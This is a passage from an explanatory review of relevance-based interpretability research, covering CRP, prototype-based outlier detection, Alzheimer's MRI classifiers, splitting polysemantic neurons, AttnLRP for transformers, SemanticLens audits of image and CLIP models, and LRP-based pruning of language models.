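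The difference mattered for the watermark on ImageNet's pictures of safes. Judging by activation, the channels involved seemed to respond to white strokes in general, but the images with the highest relevance showed that the network used these channels mainly for written characters. One of them also responded to similar watermarks on pictures of whistles, mops, screws and can openers, so several classes shared the shortcut. But the network used the same channel for a puma's whiskers and for spiders' webs, so deleting the channel could do the kind of damage that RR-ClArC tries to avoid.

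Relevance also distinguished between four channels in a VGG-16 network that looked redundant because they all reacted to buttons or keys. On a picture of a remote control, the two channels for round buttons had positive relevance and the one for keyboard keys had negative relevance. On a laptop, the pattern was nearly reversed. The fourth channel had little relevance for either class but was highly relevant for typewriter keyboards.

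However, the examples chosen by Relevance Maximization leave out anything that activates a channel strongly but plays no part in the predictions on the available images. Such features could still affect predictions on new data.

### Can people use it?

Achtibat and colleagues tested CRP on people without a background in AI, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. They trained two classifiers, one of which learned to rely on a thick black border around the image. Participants saw explanations of predictions on images with the border and had to decide whether the border had influenced the model. Five groups of 25 people each saw explanations from a different method.

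Participants using CRP and its reference images detected the border's influence in 89.1% of the cases where it existed and correctly ruled it out in 72.6% of the others. Grad-CAM, the next best method, reached 74.9% and 52.6%. Integrated gradients reached 53.7% and 49.7%, about the same as guessing, yet the participants who used it were the most confident in their answers, at about 77%. Participants rated CRP as the least clear of the five methods, perhaps because it gave them more to take in.

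The poor results for single heatmaps are consistent with Clark and colleagues' later watermark experiments. Even with CRP, the task was easier than discovering an unknown artefact, because participants knew what to look for. The CRP group also saw several heatmaps with example images, while the other groups saw one heatmap, so the study can't separate the effect of the examples from the effect of splitting the heatmap.

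### Prototypes and outliers

A network may have hundreds of relevant concepts, and nobody can check them all for every prediction. In *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023) proposed comparing each prediction with typical ones instead, a method they call prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX).

PCX first records the relevance of every neuron in a layer for each training image of a class. This gives one list of numbers, ν, per prediction. It then describes all the lists for class *k* as a mixture of bell-shaped clusters:

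$$p^k(\nu) = \sum_i \lambda_i^k \, \mathcal{N}(\nu;\, \mu_i^k, \Sigma_i^k)$$

Each cluster has a weight λ, a centre μ and a spread Σ. The centre is a prototype, a typical way for the model to arrive at that class. If a new prediction has a low value of *p*, it fits none of the clusters, and PCX flags it as an outlier. The difference ν − μ shows which concepts were more or less relevant than usual. For one flamingo, water was more relevant than in the prototype and the colour red was less relevant.

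Dreyer and colleagues tested whether relevance works better here than activation. They built prototypes for groups of related animal classes and measured how well these could detect images of other, similar animals. On three networks, relevance computed with LRP-ε scored between 70.9 and 82.8, while activations scored at most 60.8, where 50 is chance. However, prototypes based on each channel's maximum activation were more stable across different subsets of the data.

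They also fed images from four unrelated sources to networks trained on images of bird species. The sources were two sets of scenes, a set of textures, and ImageNet without its birds. The table gives the average chance, in per cent, that a method ranks one of these images as stranger than a bird picture.

| Method | VGG | ResNet | EfficientNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCX | 98.3 | 98.7 | 97.1 |
| Highest class probability | 91.2 | 93.8 | 91.0 |
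| Energy (combines all class scores) | 95.4 | 96.0 | 70.8 |
| Mahalanobis (distance in activations) | 69.7 | 90.7 | 82.1 |

PCX clearly had the best average result, but its large lead over Energy comes mostly from EfficientNet. For models trained on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, Energy did slightly better than PCX. The stronger argument for PCX is that people can see why it made a mistake. For example, it accepted a blurry picture of a scene as a normal "Windsor tie" because many training pictures of ties had such low resolution that the network had learned to treat blur as evidence for the class.

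This case also shows that a typical prediction can rely on the wrong evidence. The main prototype for ImageNet's "carton" class relied on a Chinese watermark, so a check for outliers alone would have missed the problem. A cluster of outliers in the same class contained cats sitting in cartons, and the network used the cat as evidence for the carton. Other prototypes revealed mislabeled images, such as tigers labeled "tiger cat". Someone therefore has to inspect the prototypes before using them to approve predictions. The user must also choose how many prototypes to fit, and the estimates of spread become unstable when a class has few images.

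### Alzheimer's disease in brain scans

Brain scans are a harder test because few people can tell what a highlighted region means. *Explainable concept mappings of MRI* (Tinauer, Damulina and colleagues, 2024), a joint study by the Medical University of Graz and the HHI group, applied CRP to a network that separates Alzheimer's patients from healthy people. The team used 226 scans of 117 patients and 226 scans of 219 controls of similar age and sex. They worked with maps of R2*, a measure of how fast the MRI signal decays. In grey matter, R2* rises with iron content. People with Alzheimer's often accumulate iron in the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain.

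The network correctly classified 69.7% of patients and 81.6% of controls, for a balanced accuracy of 75.6%. The team computed a CRP heatmap for each of the eight channels in the last convolutional layer. Relevance was highest in and next to the basal ganglia. The most important channel had more relevance in the left basal ganglia for controls than for patients, with almost no difference on the right. The second most important had more relevance for patients on both sides. A conventional comparison of brain regions, without a network, also found higher R2* in the patients' basal ganglia (on the left, a median of 30.8 per second against 29.0 in controls).

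This agreement makes it more plausible that the network uses signs of the disease. But the training had rewarded relevance inside the brain, and the team kept only models with at least 95% of their relevance there, so the absence of relevance on the skull was expected. The concentration of relevance around the basal ganglia is more informative, because the training did not single out that region.

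Even so, a heatmap in the right place does not prove that the network measures iron, because it might respond to the shape or size of the same structures. The team did not alter the R2* values to find out. Both groups had the same scanning protocol, but the patients came from a clinic and the controls from a community study, so the groups could also have differed in ways unrelated to the disease.

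The Graz researchers studied the same patients and controls again, without the Berlin group. *Identifying Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Strategies of Convolutional Neural Network Classifiers* (Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues, 2025) compared the relevance-guided network with one trained on skull-stripped scans, from which software had removed everything but the brain. Although the two networks were almost equally accurate, at 75.9% and 77.0%, only the guided network's heatmaps formed clusters that matched patients and controls. The other network relied more on the brain's outline and volume.

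In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues, 2025), which used a different dataset, networks reached 81.6% on skull-stripped scans. They reached 78.1% to 81.6% after the researchers reduced every scan to pure black and white, which left mainly the brain's outline. Brains shrink in Alzheimer's disease, so the outline carries real information, but a network that depends on it may be sensitive to how the software cuts out the brain.

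### Neurons with several concepts

CRP and PCX, as the group used them, treat each neuron or channel as one concept. Polysemantic neurons break this assumption because they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in ResNet-50 responds to both printed letters and orcas. Its reference images are confusing, and its relevance doesn't show which of the two the network used.

In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) assume that when a neuron responds to several concepts, each concept reaches it through its own circuit, a subgraph of the network. For example, a neuron might have an activation of 5 on both a picture of a dog and a picture of a maze. If one neuron below it contributed all 5 for the dog and another contributed all 5 for the maze, their contributions distinguish the pictures even though the activation is the same.

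PURE takes the 100 images that activate neuron *k* most and computes, for each neuron *i* in the layer below, the contribution

$$R_i = a_i \frac{\partial a_k}{\partial a_i}$$

It then groups the 100 lists of contributions with *k*-means, a standard clustering algorithm for which the user sets the number of clusters. Each cluster becomes a "virtual" neuron, though the network itself stays unchanged. PURE assigns a new image to the nearest virtual neuron.

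Dreyer and colleagues tested this on the second-to-last layers of ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, all trained on ImageNet. They cropped each image to the part that mattered to the neuron, then used CLIP, a model that places images with similar content close together, to check whether the clusters of crops were compact and far apart. On all three networks, with two to five clusters per neuron, PURE beat an earlier method that clusters activations. On ResNet-101 it did nearly as well as clustering the crops directly with DINOv2, another large image model. Clustering activations did worse because activations reflect everything in a picture. For a neuron that responds to vegetation on the horizon, the earlier method also separated images by whether they contained boats or aeroplanes.

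Splitting substantially improved only a few hundred of the 2,048 neurons in the ResNet-50 layer, which suggests that only a minority there were strongly polysemantic. Using the same number of clusters for every neuron is a weakness, since some seemed to respond to three concepts. CLIP is also an imperfect check. One neuron appeared to respond to triangular shapes, whether in toy windmills or dogs' ears, but CLIP separated the windmills from the dogs. The group had no human ratings to settle such cases.

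PURE has to analyse each neuron separately, and *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) proposes a quick score for finding the neurons worth splitting. A more basic limitation is that virtual neurons are only labels for groups of images, so researchers can't switch one off or generate an image that activates it. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025), Hesse, Fischer and colleagues therefore rewrote the network's weights to create real channels. They split a ResNet-50 channel that responded to digital clocks and cauliflowers into one channel for each, without changing the network's output. Their method needs class labels and handles two concepts at a time.

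*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) removed both restrictions. Like PURE, its method clusters contributions from the layer below, but it then divides each neuron's incoming weights among new subunits whose activations add up exactly to the original neuron's. On a DINOv2 model, the subunits scored 64.9 for the coherence of their top images, compared with 36.2 for the original neurons. Accuracy stayed at 84.3%. The best sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that approximates the activations with a larger set of features, scored 56.9 and lowered accuracy to 82.9%. The comparison did not include PURE. Because DUNE splits every neuron separately, several subunits in a layer may represent the same concept.

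## Transformers and the role of single components, 2024 to 2026

The group built CRP and PURE for convolutional image networks, but language models and many newer image models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, such as word fragments or image patches, and exchanges information between them through a mechanism called attention. Attention computes a query, a key and a value for each token. It compares a token's query with every key, and the softmax function turns the resulting scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The token's output is the weighted sum of the values:

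$$A = \operatorname{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad O = AV$$

Here *Q*, *K* and *V* hold the queries, keys and values, *d* is the length of a key, and *A* holds the weights.

### New rules for attention

The basic LRP rule assumes that a neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, with fixed weights. Softmax is not a weighted sum, and in the attention product *AV* both factors depend on the input. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) derived separate rules for these operations.

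Softmax is difficult for LRP because it gives each of *N* tokens a weight of 1/*N* even when all the scores are zero, so the scores cannot account for the whole output. For example, softmax turns scores of 1.1 and 0 into weights of about 0.75 and 0.25. One earlier variant of LRP shared the unexplained part equally between the inputs. If the larger weight has relevance 4 and the smaller one has none, the score of 0 would receive a relevance of about 1.45. LRP then divides by the score, so the relevance explodes. On the language model Llama 2, this produced relevances of up to 10¹⁵.

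AttnLRP leaves the unexplained part behind:

$$R_i = x_i\left(R'_i - s_i \sum_j R'_j\right)$$

where *x*ᵢ is a score, *s*ᵢ the weight that softmax computes from it, and *R*′ the relevance of the weights. In the example the scores receive 1.1 and 0, and the remaining 2.9 goes to a constant term. The relevance that reaches the tokens therefore no longer adds up to the model's output, although Achtibat and colleagues count the constant term as part of the total.

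Applying the basic rule to both factors of the product *AV* would pass on twice the relevance that came in, so AttnLRP gives each factor half. Shapley values, which SHAP is based on, give the same split because the product is zero if either factor is missing.

Transformers also normalise their activations by dividing them by a measure of their size or spread. A simple linear approximation of this step would leave nearly all the relevance in a constant term. AttnLRP instead treats the divisor as a fixed number and passes the relevance through unchanged. Ameen Ali and colleagues had proposed this in 2022 in their CP-LRP method, and the AttnLRP paper gives a derivation. CP-LRP also treats the attention weights as constants, which is stable but gives the queries and keys no relevance.

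### Faithfulness and cost

Achtibat and colleagues compared AttnLRP with other methods on an image transformer and three language models. They tested the image model with pixel flipping and Llama 2 with the same procedure on tokens, starting once from the most relevant parts and once from the least relevant. The score is the area between the two resulting curves. For the other two language models, the score is the share of questions for which the most relevant token belonged to the correct answer in the text. Higher is better for both scores.

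| Method | ViT-B-16, ImageNet | Llama 2 7B, film reviews | Llama 2 7B, Wikipedia | Mixtral 8x7B, questions | Flan-T5-XL, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| CP-LRP | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Attention rollout with gradients | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| AtMan | 0.70 | −0.20 | 3.31 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 | 0.10 |

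Attention rollout combines the attention weights of successive layers, and AtMan suppresses one token at a time.

AttnLRP came first or tied for first in every column, but the new attention rules contributed little to its lead on images. Adding the γ rule that AttnLRP uses for images raised CP-LRP's score from 2.53 to 6.06. The new rules helped most on Mixtral, which sends each token through a few of its "expert" subnetworks. There the attention rules raised the score from 0.50 to 0.70, and the rules for other parts of the network raised it to 0.96. However, the area AtMan highlighted on Mixtral matched the answer better than AttnLRP's did, with an overlap of 0.83 against 0.72.

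In *Revisiting LRP* (2025), Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues object that LRP methods for transformers lose relevance because they ignore positional encoding, the part of the model that represents the order of the tokens. Researchers also have to write new LRP rules for each new operation. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) tries to reduce this work by attaching the rules to the basic operations that deep-learning software records, so that they work for any architecture.

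AttnLRP takes little computing time because it needs only two forward passes and one backward pass, however long the text is, while methods such as AtMan must run the model once per token. But AttnLRP needs more memory. A machine with four 40-gigabyte graphics processors did not have enough to apply it to a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters and a text of 4,096 tokens, though it could still run the token-by-token methods. The largest model in the faithfulness tests was Mixtral, with about 47 billion parameters.

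AttnLRP and the other methods in this section need a model's weights and activations, so outsiders cannot apply them to one available only through a website or programming interface.

Like CRP, AttnLRP assigns every neuron a relevance score. The researchers applied it to Phi-1.5, a small language model, which had completed a sentence about where polar bears live with "Arctic". One of the most relevant neurons responded to texts about cold. When the researchers switched it off and strongly amplified a neuron for sweets, the model completed the sentence by placing the bears in a candy store. The result shows that these neurons can influence the output, but a few chosen examples don't show how often such edits work.

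### Searching a model with SemanticLens

Inspecting neurons individually is impractical in a large model. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, automated much of the work for image models. For each neuron, SemanticLens collects the images that activate it most, typically 30, and crops them to the relevant part. CLIP, which represents texts in the same space as images, turns each crop into a list of numbers. The average of these lists, *ϑ*, represents the neuron. Users can then search for a concept by typing its name. The system ranks the neurons by

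$$\cos(\vartheta, p) - \cos(\vartheta, p_0)$$

where *p* is CLIP's representation of the search term and *p*₀ that of an empty text. The cosine measures how closely two directions agree.

In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a search for "person" found one neuron for hijabs and another for dark skin. The network used the dark-skin neuron to recognise steel drums. Labelling whole layers can also show which concepts have no matching neuron. More than a hundred neurons responded to dogs, but none matched the cattle breeds Angus and Hereford.

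SemanticLens can also compare different models, because they can share one space. For example, an older ResNet-50 used one mop-like concept for both mops and the komondor, a dog with a coat like a mop. A more extensively trained version had a separate concept for the komondor.

For an audit, the user lists concepts that a model should and should not use for a class. SemanticLens compares every neuron with both lists, and CRP measures how much each neuron contributes. For "ox", the ResNet relied on horns and fur but also on palm trees, carts and Indian people. Dreyer and colleagues checked this with artificial images that contained palm trees, carts or Indian people but no ox. When the images contained only one of these features, the model's scores separated them almost perfectly from real pictures of oxen (an AUROC above 0.98). When they contained all three, the AUROC fell to 0.91, and "ox"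 was among the model's top five answers for more than half the images. The model also relied on spurious or background features for each of 26 further classes.

### The melanoma audit

Dermatologists look for melanoma with the ABCDE rule (asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolving). Dreyer and colleagues translated the rule into visible concepts, such as a ragged border and a blue-white veil, to audit a VGG-16 network trained on skin images. A single photograph cannot show how a lesion evolves, so they used a crusty surface to represent "evolving".

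The network had learned several valid concepts, including the blue-white veil. But neurons for reddish skin and blue plasters contributed strongly to the "not melanoma" class, and a neuron for rulers contributed slightly more to "melanoma".

To repair the network, the researchers tried removing 40 of the 512 neurons in its second-to-last layer and, separately, retraining it on data with artificial plasters, rulers and red skin added at random. Both repairs improved accuracy on clean images, with accuracy on melanomas rising from 71.4% to 72.8%. But only retraining made the network much less sensitive to the artefacts. After the neurons were removed, a red tint still reduced accuracy on harmless lesions by more than 20%. This drop was surprising because the audit had linked red skin to the harmless class. Finding the neurons for an artefact was not enough to predict or remove its effect.

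### Measuring clarity and polysemanticity

An audit is only useful if people can tell what the neurons respond to. SemanticLens estimates this from the *n* example images of a neuron, whose CLIP representations are *v*₁ to *v*ₙ. Clarity is their average similarity:

$$\text{clarity} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \cos(v_i, v_j)$$

To measure polysemanticity, the method divides the examples into two clusters, adds up the representations in each, and subtracts the cosine similarity of the two sums from 1. Suppose a neuron's examples are two identical letters and two identical orcas, and CLIP represents letters and orcas as vectors at right angles. Two of the six pairs are alike, so clarity is one third. The two cluster sums are at right angles, so polysemanticity is 1. Four identical examples would give a clarity of 1 and a polysemanticity of 0.

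The measures had a correlation above 0.74 with human judgements in studies with more than 218 participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. They were often more accurate than the participants at picking the odd one out of three concepts, though the participants may have rushed because they were paid by the task. Image transformers appear harder to interpret than ResNets by these measures. A training penalty that kept more neurons inactive made the neurons clearer, less polysemantic and less redundant.

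### Dependence on CLIP and on the strongest examples

SemanticLens relies on another neural network to interpret neurons. If that network doesn't distinguish between two concepts, the labels won't either. General versions of CLIP may also represent specialised images poorly, so the melanoma audit used a version trained on skin lesions.

The choice of examples is a separate problem, because the images that activate a neuron most may not represent what it does at ordinary activation strengths. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found evidence that supports this worry in language models. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, neurons looked about as coherent as learned sparse features when the examples came only from the strongest activations, but did noticeably worse when the examples covered the full range. Any collection of examples also depends on the dataset. *From Weights to Concepts*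 avoids this by reading concepts directly from the weights of CLIP's attention heads, without images.

Contrastive Semantic Projection, a method from 2026, adds contrasting examples to those that activate a neuron most strongly. If the strongest examples all show dogs on grass, for instance, the neuron could be responding to either the dogs or the grass. Similar pictures that don't activate it can help determine which.

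### Which features drive CLIP's answers

CLIP's own neurons are often polysemantic, so Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to study it. An SAE rewrites a layer's activations *x* as

$$x = \sum_j a_j v_j + b + \varepsilon$$

where each feature *j* has a direction *v*ⱼ and an activation *a*ⱼ, *b* is a constant and *ε* is the remaining error. Theirs had 30,000 features, with at most 64 active for any image. It produced 5,363 different concept labels on one CLIP model, compared with fewer than 500 for principal component analysis, a standard way of finding directions in data. Even so, most of the features had low clarity.

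To find the features behind a particular answer, the researchers adapted attribution patching, a technique from language-model research. It estimates how much the output *y* would fall if a feature were switched off:

$$R_j = a_j \frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

This is gradient times input, applied to features instead of pixels. A popular alternative, the Logit Lens, measures how well a feature's direction matches the text, but not how active the feature is or how it interacts with others. For example, if a feature points the same way as CLIP's representation of the whole image, making the feature slightly stronger or weaker changes only the length of that representation. CLIP compares directions, so the similarity score stays the same and the feature's attribution is about zero. The Logit Lens would still give the feature a high score whenever the image matches the text.

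When Dreyer and colleagues switched features off in order of importance, attribution patching identified the influential ones more reliably than the Logit Lens. But when they estimated importance from random images instead of images of the class in question, the Logit Lens did best. Their criticism of the Logit Lens therefore applies mainly to explanations of particular predictions or classes.

They then looked for features that contributed far more to a confident answer than they usually did for that class. They inspected these cases by hand and found more than 220 failures. The failures came from words with two meanings (such as "crane"), compound nouns (such as "Egyptian cat"), text in the image, and spurious visual correlations. Larger CLIP models generally did better.

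The red tint appeared again in a classifier trained on the representations of a CLIP model for skin lesions. Adding red to the test images lowered accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9% and raised it on other lesions from 68.1% to 82.8%. This time the effect matched the explanation, in which the feature had counted as evidence against melanoma. The team retrained the classifier with random changes along the red direction, which they found with the pattern-based method that Pahde and colleagues had developed for CAVs. After retraining, adding red lowered accuracy on melanomas by about 5 percentage points, compared with about 21 before.

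### Eight experts with a slider

An attribution suggests which feature to change, and activation steering lets a user change it and see the result. In *From Attribution to Action* (2026), Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues added steering to the SemanticLens web tool. A slider *m* between −1 and 1 changes a feature's activation from *a* to *a*(1 + *m*), so −1 switches the feature off and 1 doubles its activation.

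Eight machine-learning researchers and engineers, seven of them new to steering, used the tool to debug CLIP in sessions of about 40 minutes. In one task, text in the picture caused a wrong answer. In the other, replacing a man with a woman shifted the predicted job towards lower-status professions. Participants first saw only the attributions and then received the sliders.

All eight moved from inspecting features to testing them by intervention, and all corrected both errors. Six stated a hypothesis before their first intervention, and the other two found a solution by trial and error. Seven mostly switched off suspicious features, while only two strengthened the features they wanted. Six said afterwards that they based their trust on how the model responded to their changes.

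Every participant ran a test, which is not surprising because the session gave them sliders and a wrong answer to fix. The errors were also easy to see in the pictures. One participant fixed the text error on the fourth attempt without recognising what was wrong, so a corrected answer does not show that the user has understood the cause.

Three of the eight participants worried that changing one feature could have side effects on others, and three pointed out that fixing one image does not establish that the fix works elsewhere. Two feared that strong steering could damage the model's overall performance. Only one participant correctly understood what the slider did to the activation. Labarta and colleagues note that steering always came second, so some of the change in how people reasoned may reflect practice.

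### Pruning and circuits in language models

In language models, the group has gone beyond changing single units. In 2025, Sayed Mohammad Vakilzadeh Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues introduced SparC3, which uses LRP to prune Llama and OPT models. It scores the relevance of the model's parts on a set of reference texts and removes the parts that score low. Researchers can also use the scores to isolate the circuit for one task, or to find and remove parts that matter for toxic outputs but not for ordinary text. A part that seems unimportant on the reference texts may still be necessary for something else, which makes removing it risky.

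*The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) reports damage of this kind in models that write out their reasoning before answering. Pruning the models according to each part's importance for the final answer made reasoning accuracy collapse. Perplexity, a common measure of how well a model predicts text, barely changed, so it would not have revealed the damage. The study also could not locate importance in groups smaller than about 100 neurons, because the effects of single neurons cancelled each other out. Examples like the ice bear neuron may therefore be unusual.

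It is also unclear which components are best for tracing circuits. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 transcoders, which are sparse substitutes for a layer of a transformer and close relatives of SAEs. In late layers, features that closely matched a single neuron made up about half of all feature activations. Unlike most others, these features reappeared when the researchers retrained a transcoder. The researchers also built circuits directly from neurons with *RelP* (2025), a relevance-based method for tracing circuits in language models. Single neurons are thus a better starting point than commonly thought, but they miss fine detail. For common two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded to the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the best neuron almost never did.
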